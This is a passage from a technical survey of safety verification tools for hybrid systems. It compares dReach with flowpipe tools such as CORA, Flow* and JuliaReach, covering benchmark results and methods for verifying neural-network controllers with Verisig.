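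Three other controllers had higher failure probabilities, the highest between 0.971 and 1. For them, "failure" also included missing increasingly strict targets for keeping glucose close to the desired level, so the higher probabilities do not mean that they were more dangerous. In 1,000 simulated days, glucose left the safe range on 17 to 22 per cent of days under each of the four controllers, always briefly and never by falling too low, which is the more dangerous direction.

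Shmarov and colleagues also used ProbReach's exact mode to find the largest first meal after which each controller keeps the modelled patient safe for 12 hours. The limit is about 88 grams, compared with 69 grams for the constant dose. They attribute the remaining failures to the second meal, which averages 90 grams. That can only be part of the explanation, because more than half of the second meals exceed 88 grams but only about a fifth of the days fail. The limit applies to a patient who starts from a steady state, whereas insulin from the first meal may still be acting when the second begins.

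In this model, the controller reads blood glucose continuously and without error. A real device takes measurements at intervals, and each measurement would add a jump to the model. Shmarov, Bartocci and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, include noisy measurements every five minutes. With 288 control periods in a day, each with its own random error, there are far too many random parameters for the exact method. They instead use a fast simulator without numerical guarantees to find candidate gains, then use ProbReach to compute a confidence interval for each candidate by sampling.

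The aim was a safety probability of at least 0.95. The best insulin controller had an interval from 0.942 to 0.992, so it narrowly missed the target. The interval's width may be the reason, since an interval 0.05 wide passes only if its midpoint is at least 0.975. If the true probability is near the midpoint of 0.967, an interval 0.02 wide would probably be enough, but it would require about six times as many samples. In a second application, controlling the air-fuel mixture in an engine, a controller that used only the current error was safe with a probability between 0.783 and 0.834. Adding the accumulated error raised this to between 0.954 and 1.

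The stated 99 per cent confidence applies to one controller at a time. The procedure may test several candidates and accept the first that passes, which raises the probability of accepting an unsafe one by chance. Testing the chosen controller again on new samples would remove this bias.

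## Choosing between delta-reachability and reachable-set tools

dReach searches for a single trajectory to the goal. Most tools for nonlinear hybrid systems take a different approach, which Gao and colleagues already called the mainstream one in 2014. They start with the whole set of initial states and compute a flowpipe, a chain of sets that together contain every state the system can reach over time. If no set in the chain meets the unsafe set, the system is safe. Flow*, CORA and JuliaReach all work this way.

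### How a flowpipe tool works

A flowpipe tool advances in short time steps, and its precision depends on how it stores the set between steps. Boxes work poorly because of the wrapping effect. CORA mostly uses zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre and several vectors called generators. It contains every point reached by adding to the centre each generator multiplied by some number between −1 and 1. If the dynamics rotate the set, CORA rotates the centre and the generators, and the set keeps its shape. Stored as a zonotope, the rotating square whose enclosing box grew to 16 times its width would stay the same size.

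CORA replaces nonlinear equations with a linear approximation at each step, bounds the error, and adds this bound to the set as extra generators. When the error is too large, CORA can use a polynomial approximation instead. The number of generators keeps growing, so CORA merges some of them when it exceeds a user-chosen limit, which makes the set simpler but slightly larger.

Flow* and JuliaReach use Taylor models, which consist of a polynomial and an interval for the error. Take dx/dt = −x with start values in [1, 2], and write the start as 1.5 + 0.5r, with r between −1 and 1. After 0.1 time units, the second-order Taylor model is 1.3575 + 0.4525r plus an error between −0.00034 and −0.00013. The next step continues from this expression instead of an interval, so the tool can still track which start values lead to which end values. In systems with several variables, the polynomials all use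 the same initial deviations, which preserves relations between variables that a box would lose.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) explains how JuliaReach makes the error bound reliable. JuliaReach first computes the polynomial without any guarantee and derives the step length from the last two coefficients. It then guesses an interval for the error and substitutes the polynomial plus this interval into the integral form of the differential equation. If the result lies within the polynomial plus the interval, so do the true solutions. Otherwise, JuliaReach enlarges the interval or shortens the step. Validated integrators such as CAPD use the same kind of test for their rough enclosure.

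At a jump, the tool intersects each set in the flowpipe with the guard, applies the reset, and keeps the part that satisfies the next mode's invariant. Often many sets intersect the guard. In the thermostat example, with steps of 0.01 time units, the heater can turn on from about 54 sets, then off from about 35, then on again from about 54. Following each set separately through these three jumps would produce about 100,000 flowpipes.

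Many tools therefore enclose all the sets that cross a guard in one larger set. *A Cegar-centric Bounded Reachability Analysis for Compositional Affine Hybrid Systems* (Kundu, Sarkar and Ray, 2025) takes this approach. For the thermostat, this loses no precision, because the sets fill the interval from 18 to 19 degrees. With several variables, the larger set usually includes states that the system cannot reach.

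### One trajectory or all of them

Reachable-set tools compute a flowpipe without using the unsafe set, so it covers all reachable states, including those irrelevant to the question. dReach includes the unsafe set in its formula from the start and uses it to discard initial states, durations and parameter values that cannot lead there. According to Gao and colleagues, the advantage is that the solver looks for one counterexample and never has to store the complete reachable set.

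The analyst can reuse the complete set, though. A single flowpipe for the bouncing ball gives an upper bound on its height after the first bounce, which can be compared with any number of thresholds. dReach would need a new query for each threshold.

A flowpipe that intersects the unsafe set is as inconclusive as a "delta-unsafe" answer, because the overlap may contain only states that no trajectory reaches. Unlike that answer, a flowpipe does not include a witness to simulate, so it shows which unsafe states may be reachable but not how the system would reach them.

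### A polynomial system that defeats dReach

According to Gao and colleagues, Flow* efficiently computes a tight enclosure for the polynomial system on which CAPD's enclosures blow up and dReach does not finish. With a = x − 2, b = y + 2 and c = z − 1, the equations are:

- da/dt = −9a − 7b + c + 0.2ab + 0.1bc + 0.1ac + 0.5c²
- db/dt = 6a + 4b + c
- dc/dt = 3a + 2b − 2.5c

The system has only three variables, no jumps and no functions more complicated than products. It is also stable. Trajectories near the point where a, b and c are all zero spiral towards it, and in the long run their distance from it shrinks by about 60 per cent per time unit.

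Gao and colleagues do not analyse why CAPD fails here, but a calculation with the linear terms shows how sensitive the system is to wrapping. If an integrator replaced its set with an axis-aligned box after every very short step, the box would grow by a factor of about 1,200 per time unit while the true set shrank. CAPD uses a less crude method, so the calculation does not fully explain its failure. The paper gives no initial set, time horizon or running time for Flow*, so we cannot tell from the example how much the tools differ.

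Gao and colleagues point out that Flow*, or any other tool that computes reachable sets, could replace CAPD, because pruning only requires a set that contains every true end state. Flow*'s Taylor models meet this condition, as do CAPD's enclosures.

Even with a better integrator, dReal would lose some of the precision at every jump, because it stores the states between flows as boxes. Backward pruning would also remain difficult. In reverse time, some of this system's trajectories separate by a factor of about 290 per time unit, and even a perfect enclosure has to grow as fast as the true set.

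### Running times on the same models

Kundu and colleagues compared dReach with several tools for affine systems, in which the rates of change are linear functions of the variables plus constants or bounded inputs. SpaceEx and XSpeed compute flowpipes. SAT-Reach-C, which Kundu and colleagues developed, combines flowpipes with a SAT solver. All tools ran on a 12-core Intel i7-12700K with limits of 20 minutes and 16 GB of memory, and dReach used δ = 0.001. The table shows some of the results:

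| Model | Modes | Jumps | dReach | SpaceEx | XSpeed | SAT-Reach-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator with 16 filters, unsafe | 4 | 3 | 12.2 s | 0.24 s | 1.10 s | 1.16 s |
| Two moving objects, unsafe | 81 | 6 | 22.9 s | 73.5 s | 165 s | 0.50 s |
| Three moving objects, safe | 729 | 6 | 67.3 s | timeout | timeout | 0.65 s |
| Three moving objects, unsafe | 729 | 9 | out of memory | timeout | timeout | 1.33 s |
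| Reactor with five rods, safe | 1,458 | 30 | 23.5 s | 0.06 s | 1.16 s | 1.64 s |
| Reactor with five rods, unsafe | 1,458 | 30 | timeout | timeout | timeout | 7.09 s |
| Network with seven stations, unsafe | 279,936 | 30 | 83.0 s | 22.0 s | timeout | 0.19 s |

dReach was faster than both pure flowpipe tools on the moving objects, where each object crosses a grid of nine cells and the number of modes multiplies with every object. It was far slower on the oscillator, which has 18 variables but only four modes.

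The comparison is unfair to dReach. All the models are affine or simpler, so the other tools could use specialised methods, while dReach treated the equations as general nonlinear ones. Kundu and colleagues wrote the models for SpaceEx and converted them for dReach with the translator Hyst. For one group of models, the translation alone exceeded the time limit, and the tables list this as a dReach timeout. For the unsafe models, they also set SpaceEx's iteration limit by trial and error to the smallest value that reached the unsafe states, which saved SpaceEx unnecessary computation.

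The safe reactor model is a poor test for another reason. SAT-Reach-C computed only one flowpipe for it, in the initial mode, so apparently no jump out of that mode was possible. If so, the model is safe only because it never leaves its initial mode, and SpaceEx's runtime of 0.06 seconds is little evidence of its speed on systems that do switch.

Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of dReach with HyComp has the same bias. HyComp converts a hybrid automaton into a system of discrete steps and handles linear, affine and polynomial dynamics. Neither comparison tests the sines, exponentials and sigmoids that Gao and colleagues designed dReach to handle.

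### Flowpipe tools in the ARCH competition

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition between verification tools, which had its tenth edition in 2026. dReach did not take part in the nonlinear category in 2020, 2021 or any year from 2023 to 2026. *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2020) includes Flow*, but *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report* (Geretti, 2021) does not. *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* lists six tools: Ariadne, CORA, DynIbex, JuliaReach, KeYmaera X and Verse. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre Dit Sandretto and colleagues) and *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2025) list the same tools except Verse.

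A separate category covers bounded model checking of systems with piecewise constant dynamics, which searches for a counterexample with a limited number of jumps. dReach is also missing from the five tools in *ARCH-COMP20 category report* (Bu, Abate and colleagues) and the five in *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Bu, Frehse and colleagues). Only BACH, SAT-Reach and XSpeed remained in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) and *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025). dReach may still have entered the competition before 2020 or in one of the few later categories that these reports do not cover.

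The 2026 results show what current flowpipe tools can do. One benchmark is a model of enzyme activity with seven variables and products of variables, over 20 time units. The initial set is a box that extends a distance W from its centre in every direction. The table gives the computing time and the final width of the enclosure for one of the variables:

| W | Ariadne | CORA | DynIbex | JuliaReach |
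|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24 s, 0.004 | 9.3 s, 0.004 | 12 s, 0.01 | 1.1 s, 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 99 s, 0.029 | 17 s, 0.042 | 29 s, 0.40 | 0.7 s, 0.019 |
| 0.1 | 299 s, 0.21 | 248 s, 0.060 | 1,820 s, 2.07 | 0.9 s, 0.031 |

A box with W = 0.1 is 0.2 wide. JuliaReach's final enclosure is much narrower than that, as it should be for a stable system. DynIbex's is ten times as wide, even though DynIbex split the initial box into 64 parts. JuliaReach's times stay almost constant partly because its developers allowed a larger error for the larger boxes. Such tuning is normal in the competition, so the times depend on the developers' skill with their own tools as well as on the tools.

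A pair of coupled oscillators with an uncertain coupling strength proved harder. JuliaReach verified it in 0.4 seconds. CORA needed 571 seconds, after its developers had split the initial set into 13 parts and inserted two artificial guards to keep the enclosure small. Ariadne did not finish. (The report's text says that CORA did not finish either, which contradicts its own table and settings.)

Some running times are not comparable because the tools solved different problems. In a traffic benchmark, a controller steers a car along a planned path despite disturbances that may change at any moment. CORA verified the controller in 152 seconds and JuliaReach in 32, but JuliaReach cannot represent such disturbances and treated them as unknown constants, which is an easier problem. Geretti and colleagues therefore do not rank the tools. *ARCH-COMP’26 Repeatability Evaluation* independently checked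 five of the six nonlinear tools and none of the bounded model checkers.

Guards are still difficult for reachable-set tools. In another benchmark, a spacecraft approaching a space station may abort at any time between 120 and 150 minutes, much as the thermostat may switch anywhere within a range. Ariadne could not finish because it produced too many separate trajectories and has no way to merge them. JuliaReach grouped the sets at the guard and finished in 61 seconds. CORA also enclosed the crossing sets in a common shape and finished in 37 seconds.

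### Combining a logical search with flowpipes

Gao and colleagues expected in 2014 that practical tools could combine both approaches. SAT-Reach-C does this for affine systems with several components that run in parallel:

1. A SAT solver looks for a sequence of modes and jumps that leads to an unsafe mode, ignoring the continuous variables.
2. The tool computes a flowpipe along this sequence only.
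3. If the flowpipe cannot pass one of the guards, the tool adds a constraint that rules out this sequence and all others with the same beginning. Then it returns to the first step.
4. If the flowpipe reaches the unsafe set, the tool stops with the answer "unknown". If no sequences are left, the system is safe within the bounds.

HNSolve directs dReal in a similar way, but SAT-Reach-C also avoids building the combined automaton and stores flowpipes for reuse when two sequences share a beginning. On a model with 390,625 modes and 25 jumps, reuse reduced the time from 3,054 to 662 seconds. dReach, SpaceEx and XSpeed all failed on this model.

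SAT-Reach-C does not help when there is little to search. On an oscillator with 64 filters, which has 66 variables and four modes, SpaceEx took 3 seconds and SAT-Reach-C took 23 seconds. When a flowpipe meets the unsafe set, the correct result is also "unknown", although the tables list these models as unsafe. An earlier version, SAT-Reach, can look for an actual unsafe trajectory by joining pieces of simulated trajectories.

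### Which tool for which problem

For systems with many modes, the choice depends on the dynamics. SAT-Reach-C suits affine dynamics, and BACH, which checks each sequence with linear constraints, was even faster on most of the linear models. For nonlinear dynamics, dReach or STLmc is the better starting point if the number of jumps is moderate. A flowpipe tool is the better choice for a system with few modes and many variables.

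Large initial sets make safety harder to prove with dReach, because the solver may have to split the set in every dimension. A Taylor-model tool such as JuliaReach can often handle the whole set at once. A large initial set may help dReach find a counterexample, though, because it offers more trajectories to choose from.

Long horizons are difficult for both approaches unless the dynamics pull trajectories together, as in the enzyme model. Proving safety for all time may be easier than covering a long horizon. PRoTECT searches for a barrier certificate, a function whose sign separates the reachable states from the unsafe ones because no trajectory can cross its zero level. It proved the enzyme model safe for all time in 4.4 seconds, less time than most tools needed to cover 20 time units, but it accepts only polynomial equations without jumps. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, handles jumps and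 unlimited time, but it completed only simplified versions of several benchmarks.

Transcendental functions, such as sines and exponentials, rule out PRoTECT and the affine tools, but they don't alone require dReach, since CORA, DynIbex and JuliaReach all handled the sines, cosines and tangents in the traffic model. dReach has the advantage when such functions also appear in guards or complicated logical conditions, or when the analyst wants the solver to find unknown parameters. CORA or DynIbex is more suitable for disturbances that vary over time, because dReach's treatment of invariants makes nondeterministic flows difficult to handle.

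A flowpipe tool suits an analyst who needs bounds on all reachable states, and dReach suits one who needs a concrete failure to study. For safety analysis, it often makes sense to start with CORA or JuliaReach, which are still maintained. If the flowpipe avoids the unsafe set, the proof is complete. If it overlaps the unsafe set, dReach can search the same model for a witness. A "safe" answer would show that the overlap was a false alarm, provided that dReach's bounds cover the same trajectories.

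## Adding a neural controller to the model

The controllers so far have consisted of a few guards and resets, such as the thermostat's rule for switching the heater. A neural controller computes its output from a formula with hundreds or thousands of learned constants. dReach has no special construct for networks, so the modeller has to express them through flows and jumps. The modeller can do this in more than one way, and the choice changes both the size of the reachability formula and how delta affects the controller.

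### The network and the control period

A feedforward network passes its inputs through a series of layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function a. Layer i turns a vector y into a(Wᵢy + bᵢ), where the matrix Wᵢ contains the weights and the vector bᵢ contains the biases. The last layer usually has no activation function, and the layers before it are called hidden layers. Verification starts after training is finished, so all weights and biases are fixed.

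The activation functions here are the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1, which rises from −1 to 1. Many other networks use the piecewise linear function max(0, x). Specialised solvers handle those networks well, but *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) points out that these solvers cannot in general represent the nonlinear motion of the plant, the system that the network controls.

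Most verification methods assume a sampled controller. With a control period T, the network h reads the measurements y at times 0, T, 2T and so on, and holds its output u constant in between:

u(t) = h(y(kT)) for kT ≤ t < (k + 1)T

Under continuous feedback, the network computes its output from the current measurements at every moment, so u(t) = h(y(t)) and the network becomes part of the plant's differential equation.

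A safety proof for continuous feedback does not apply to a sampled controller unless the sampling period T is short enough. For example, suppose the plant dx/dt = u has the one-neuron controller u = −3 tanh(x), x starts between −0.1 and 0.1, and |x| ≥ 1 is unsafe. Under continuous feedback, x always moves towards zero, so the system is safe. With T = 1, the controller overshoots. From x = 0.1, the values at successive sampling times are −0.20, 0.39, −0.72 and 1.13, and x ends up swinging between about −1.29 and 1.29. With T = 0.1, x settles at zero.

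Shorter control periods usually improve control but make verification harder. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) note in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that shorter periods mean more control steps to analyse over the same time span, and that analysis errors accumulate at each step. In earlier work they cite, raising the control frequency reduced the set of states that could be proved safe. In dReach, halving the period doubles the number of jumps needed to cover the same time span.

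### The network as a term

dReal accepts exponentials, so the modeller can write the network into the model as an ordinary expression. For a sampled controller, this expression goes into the reset of a jump that occurs once per period. The one-neuron example needs a single mode, with the flow dx/dt = u, du/dt = 0 and dc/dt = 1 and the invariant c ≤ 1, where c is a clock. Its jump leads back to the same mode:

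`(c = 1) ==> @1 (and (x' = x) (c' = 0) (u' = -3 * (1 - 2 / (1 + exp(2 * x)))))`

The initial condition must also require u = −3 tanh(x), since otherwise u would be arbitrary during the first period. The example first becomes unsafe in its fourth period, after three jumps, so dReach can correctly return "safe" for k = 2 but must return "delta-unsafe" for k = 3.

This model assumes that the network computes its output instantly. To include a computing delay, the modeller can store the new output in a separate variable and copy it to u when the delay is over, which takes a second jump per period.

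As with other functions, the solver gets tighter bounds if the activation function is written so that each variable appears only once. For x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives the exact range of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is 0.5 to 0.731. For the equivalent form eˣ/(eˣ + 1), it gives 0.269 to 1.359, even though the sigmoid is always below 1.

Writing a network with several layers as a single expression repeats shared terms. With two hidden layers of 16 neurons and one output, the expression contains 256 first-layer sigmoids, although only 16 of them are different. A third such layer would raise the number to 4,096. The modeller can avoid this repetition by giving each neuron its own variable and equation. These equations can be added alongside the one for u because a jump condition may be any formula that relates old and new values.

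For continuous feedback, the expression goes into the flow instead. The example becomes dx/dt = −3 tanh(x), with no clock and no sampling jumps. This makes the formula much shorter, but the integrator has to enclose the solutions of an equation that contains the whole network.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues present their method as the first to verify continuously acting neural controllers. In theory, dReach could already handle flows that contain a neural network, though its heart-cell models contained only one or two sigmoids. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues keep the network out of the flow by dividing the state space into cells, fitting a linear function to the network around each cell, and adding an interval to cover the difference. The interval makes the flow nondeterministic, so this approach suits CORA, the tool they use, better than dReach.

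Earlier work has given the network directly to a nonlinear SMT solver. *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) derives a candidate barrier certificate from simulations of the closed loop and checks it with such a solver. The solver accepts arbitrary nonlinear activation functions, so the network needs no conversion.

### The sigmoid as a differential equation

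Verisig, a tool developed at the University of Pennsylvania, converts the network into a hybrid automaton without exponentials. The conversion relies on a property of the sigmoid's derivative. Since σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), we have 1 − σ(x) = e⁻ˣ/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and therefore

dσ/dx = e⁻ˣ/(1 + e⁻ˣ)² = σ(x)(1 − σ(x)).

Now fix a neuron's weighted sum s, including its bias, and define z(t) = σ(ts), where t is an artificial time unrelated to the plant's. By the chain rule,

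dz/dt = s · z(1 − z), with z(0) = σ(0) = 0.5 and z(1) = σ(s).

Solving this equation from an initial value of 0.5 over one unit of artificial time therefore gives exactly the neuron's output. Its right-hand side is a polynomial, so tools limited to polynomial equations can handle it too.

Each hidden layer becomes a mode in which all its neurons follow their equations in parallel. The automaton stores the neuron values in a vector z, the weighted sums in a vector s, the output in u and the artificial time in t. In a network with L layers, of which the last is linear, the modes are:

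| Mode | Flow | Guard | Reset on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | everything constant except t | t = 0 | z = 0.5, s = W₁y + b₁, t = 0 |
| Hidden layer i, for i < L − 1 | dz/dt = s · z(1 − z) for each neuron | t = 1 | z = 0.5, s = Wᵢ₊₁z + bᵢ₊₁, t = 0 |
| Last hidden layer | as above | t = 1 | u = W_L z + b_L, t = 0 |
| Output | everything constant | none | none |

The invariants t ≤ 0 in the input mode and t ≤ 1 in the hidden layers force each jump to happen on time.

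The table corrects two slips in the published definition, which Ivanov and colleagues repeat in a later journal article. The matrices in the resets are numbered one too low, so the first jump refers to a nonexistent matrix W₀. More seriously, the jump into the output mode does not reset t, which is 1 then, but the output mode's invariant requires t ≤ 0. If t keeps its value, the automaton can never enter the output mode, and every safety claim about u is vacuously true.

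For tanh, the equation is dz/dt = s(1 − z²), and the starting value has to change from 0.5 to tanh(0) = 0. With a starting value of 0.5, the neuron would return tanh(s + 0.549) instead of tanh(s).

Ivanov and colleagues illustrate the conversion with a network that has two inputs and two hidden neurons:

u = 3σ(0.3a + 0.2b + 0.1) + 5σ(0.1a + 0.5b + 0.2), with a in [2, 3] and b in [1, 2]

The automaton has three modes. It starts with the inputs, jumps at once to the hidden layer, follows the two equations for one time unit, and then computes u:

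| a, b | Weighted sums | Neurons at t = 0 | Neurons at t = 0.5 | Neurons at t = 1 | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.611, 0.611 | 0.711, 0.711 | 5.69 |
| 2.5, 1.5 | 1.15, 1.2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.640, 0.646 | 0.760, 0.769 | 6.12 |
| 3, 2 | 1.4, 1.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.668, 0.679 | 0.802, 0.818 | 6.49 |

All the weights are positive and the sigmoid is increasing, so u is smallest in the first row and largest in the last. The true range of u is about [5.69, 6.49].

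To close the loop, the modeller combines the network's automaton with the plant's. *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) uses one clock for physical time and another for the network's artificial time. When the physical clock reaches T, the combined automaton leaves the plant's mode and passes through the network's modes. Physical time does not advance in these modes, so all the plant's variables must have zero derivatives. The automaton then returns to the plant's mode with the new value of u.

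### Is the problem decidable?

Tarski showed that questions about polynomial inequalities over the real numbers are decidable, but a sigmoid network adds exponentials. Ivanov and colleagues prove in a 2018 paper that a question about such a network's outputs can be written as a formula with polynomials and exponentials if the network's parameters are rational and the conditions on its inputs and outputs are polynomial. Nobody knows whether such formulas are decidable in general. They are if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials, is true.

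For one hidden layer, Ivanov and colleagues prove decidability without the conjecture, but only under additional conditions. A change of variables turns the exponentials into powers. With A = e^(−a/10) and B = e^(−b/10), the neurons in the two-neuron example become 1/(1 + A³B²e^(−0.1)) and 1/(1 + AB⁵e^(−0.2)), so the only exponentials left are constants. The proof requires these constants and the limits of A and B to be rational. With a second hidden layer, the method fails because the exponents would contain the outputs of the first layer.

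The example does not meet these conditions because e^(0.1) is irrational. So is e raised to any other nonzero rational power, which excludes any network with an ordinary nonzero decimal bias in its hidden layer. Ivanov and colleagues remark in 2018 that arbitrarily small changes to the weights are enough to meet the conditions, and in 2020 that the input intervals can be enlarged slightly. Enlarging the intervals keeps a safety proof valid but does not solve the problem with the biases. Changing the biases gives a result for a slightly different network.

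The theorem is also of little practical use. The published proof uses the product of all the weights' denominators, although any common denominator would work. In the example, the proof uses 1,000 where 10 would be enough, so the powers of A and B go as high as 500.

In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) consider networks that may contain sigmoids, tanh, max(0, x) and a logarithmic unit, ln(max(0, x) + 1). They show that an algorithm for deciding exact questions about such networks would give an algorithm for deciding the theory of the real numbers with exponentials, and vice versa. Whether that theory is decidable is Tarski's problem, which has been open since the 1950s. Because the class includes the logarithmic unit, the theorem leaves open whether networks with only sigmoids are equally hard.

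Allowing an error removes the obstacle. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier result that the problem is NP-complete for networks with Lipschitz-continuous activation functions if a solver only has to decide whether the network's output can reach −ε instead of 0. This tolerance resembles delta but applies only to the final output.

Ivanov and colleagues obtain a similar result for delta-decidability by noting that the converted network is a hybrid automaton with computable functions, so the theorem behind dReach applies. The theorem would apply even without the conversion. They also say delta-decidability means that the problem becomes decidable once all constraints are relaxed by delta. This is not quite right, because deciding exactly whether the relaxed formula is true can be as hard as deciding the original.

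Ivanov and colleagues define closed-loop safety for all times t ≥ 0, but the theorem extends to the closed loop only within bounds.

### What delta does to the network

Delta loosens every constraint in the formula, so its effect on the controller depends on how many constraints describe the network. If the whole network is a single term in a reset, u′ = h(x) becomes |u′ − h(x)| ≤ δ, and the output is off by at most δ for the given inputs. If every neuron has its own equation, each neuron can be off by up to δ, and the weights of the next layer multiply these errors.

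Verisig's encoding has the most constraints that delta can loosen. Each neuron may start anywhere within δ of 0.5, its weighted sum may be off by up to δ, and its final value may differ from the true solution by up to another δ. Delta also loosens the artificial clock's reset, its flow and the guard t = 1, so a layer may stop up to 3δ too early or 2δ too late.

The two-neuron example shows the difference. Suppose the question is whether u can reach 6.5, which is 0.0056 above its true maximum. The following figures come from a hand calculation that adds up the first-order effects of all the loosened constraints, including those on the inputs and the goal:

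| Encoding | Total loosening of u | "Safe" is the only correct answer if δ is below |
|---|---|---|
| Network as one term | 4.4δ | 0.0013 |
| One equation per neuron | 12δ | 0.00045 |
| Verisig's automaton | 22δ | 0.00025 |

With dReach's default of δ = 0.001, the solver must return "safe" for the one-term version but may return "delta-unsafe" for the other two, although all three describe the same function.

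More layers can amplify the error further. The slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4. If each of 16 neurons is off by e and all the weights to the next layer have size 2, a neuron's weighted sum can be off by 32e and its output by 8e. After another such layer, the error can reach 64e. For tanh, whose slope can be 1, the factor per layer is 32 instead of 8. These are worst cases. The actual error can be smaller because errors partly cancel when weights have different signs, and neurons near the flat ends of the curve pass on very little of it.

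The loop then feeds the error back to the network through the plant. In the one-neuron example with T = 1, a small deviation near x = 0 doubles each period, so an error of 0.001 would grow to about 0.5 in nine periods. With T = 0.1, a deviation shrinks by 30 per cent each period, and the errors add up to at most a few times δ.

As with the bouncing ball, only some of these perturbations are realistic. Real controllers have rounding errors and slightly irregular sampling times, but a neuron evaluation that lasts 1.002 units of artificial time exists only in the model. The analyst can check whether a witness depends on such unrealistic perturbations by computing the network's output exactly for the states in the witness.

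### How large the formula becomes

The following rough estimate of the formula's size assumes a plant with two variables, a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons and one output, and a run of 100 control steps. It comes from a calculation rather than a measurement.

In Verisig's encoding, the automaton has 37 variables: 16 neuron values, 16 weighted sums, the output, two clocks and two plant variables. Each flow has 76 unknowns, which are a start and an end value for every variable, a duration and a mode. A control step takes at least four jumps, from the plant to the input mode, through the two hidden layers, and back to the plant, or five if the output mode is kept separate. With four jumps per step, 100 steps take 400 jumps and 401 flows.

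In the direct encoding, the automaton has only the two plant variables, the output, and one clock, so each flow has 10 unknowns. Each control step takes one jump.

| Encoding | Jumps | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Network as one term | 100 | 1,010 |
| One equation per neuron | 100 | 4,210 |
| Verisig's automaton, four jumps per step | 400 | 30,476 |
| Verisig's automaton, five jumps per step | 500 | 38,076 |

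Verisig's encoding would need about 50 times as many variables as the largest heart-cell formula from 2013, which had 616. The largest formula that Gao and colleagues list in their 2014 experiments has 293 variables. Even the smallest version in the table has more variables and more jumps than the published examples.

The running time depends on more than the number of variables. The network's modes always run in the same order, so the solver need not search through mode sequences, and a run from a single starting point would be little more than a simulation. The problem is harder when the starting states fill a box, because each enclosure then adds some error. In Verisig's encoding, the integrator also has to enclose 3,200 sigmoid equations over the 100 steps. In the direct encoding, dReal evaluates 3,200 exponentials instead, which takes much less computation.

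Ivanov and colleagues named dReach as a possible back end in 2018 but used Flow* for their case studies. They report that Flow* handled systems with a few hundred variables. dReach apparently could not handle more than a few dozen in their examples, though this reading assumes that the printed sentence is missing a "not". They do not say whether they also tried dReach with the network written as a term, which would have been a fairer test.

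### Dropping the artificial time

Two years later, Ivanov and colleagues found that integrating the sigmoid equations limited Verisig's scalability, and they removed that step. The new version still treats the network as a series of modes, but the modes no longer have flow. It represents each neuron's output as a Taylor model, a polynomial with an error interval, as the flowpipe tools do. The tool bounds the neuron's weighted sum, expands the sigmoid around the middle of that range, and uses Taylor's theorem to bound the error.

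Ivanov and colleagues work through an example with the neuron σ(0.2y + 0.1), whose weighted sum lies between 0.094 and 0.2768. A second-order expansion around the midpoint, 0.1854, has an error of at most about 0.000016 in either direction. The error interval printed in the article is wrong because it contains only negative numbers, but the error at the midpoint is exactly zero. A tool that used this interval would miss real outputs, so its safety proofs would be unreliable. An implementation should compute the bounds separately on each side of the midpoint.

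Taylor models also preserve relations between neurons that dReal's boxes lose. Consider u = 5σ(x) − 5σ(0.9x) for x between 0 and 1. The two neurons rise together, so u stays between 0 and about 0.10. A solver that stores only an interval for each neuron must also include cases where one is high and the other is low, which gives a range from −1.05 to 1.16. dReal would have to split the range of x to tighten this range.

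The error intervals of Taylor models also grow from layer to layer. *Verisig 2.0*, by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, therefore rotates the set of weighted sums before each layer so that it lines up better with the coordinate axes, which reduces the wrapping effect. When an error interval becomes too large, the tool replaces the Taylor model with a slightly larger one that has no error interval, so later steps can again track the whole set symbolically. Neurons in the same layer do not depend on each other, so the tool can process them on separate cores.

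## What has been verified with neural controllers in the loop

There appears to be no published case of dReach verifying a system with a neural controller, or of dReal doing so using its differential-equation constraints, though one could exist in a thesis or workshop paper. Ivanov and colleagues came closest with Verisig, but they ran their experiments in Flow*. Other researchers have applied dReal to neural controllers without using it to solve differential equations. They propose a barrier certificate and use dReal to search for a state that violates it.

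### Verisig on a car and a quadrotor

Ivanov and colleagues first tested Verisig on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and reward. A car in a valley has to reach the top of the hill on its right. Its position p and velocity v change in discrete steps:

- pₖ₊₁ = pₖ + vₖ
- vₖ₊₁ = vₖ + 0.0015uₖ − 0.0025 cos(3pₖ)

The network outputs a control u between −1 and 1. The engine can therefore add at most 0.0015 to the velocity per step, while the slope can reduce it by up to 0.0025, so the car must first reverse up the left hill to gain momentum. It starts at rest at a position between −0.6 and −0.4. Each step subtracts 0.1u² from the reward, and reaching the top adds 100.

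By convention, a controller has solved the problem if its reward averages at least 90 over 100 random starts. Ivanov and colleagues instead checked whether the reward is at least 90 from every start. Their network had two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons and a tanh output. They divided the starting positions into 13 intervals because the network acts very differently from different positions, which widens the enclosures.

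Flow* verified 12 of the intervals in 465 to 1,424 seconds each, just under three hours in total. For ten of them, it showed that the car arrives within 100 steps, which guarantees a reward of at least 90 because 100 steps reduce the reward by at most 10. The other two intervals needed up to 109 and 112 steps, so the number of steps alone did not guarantee a reward of 90.

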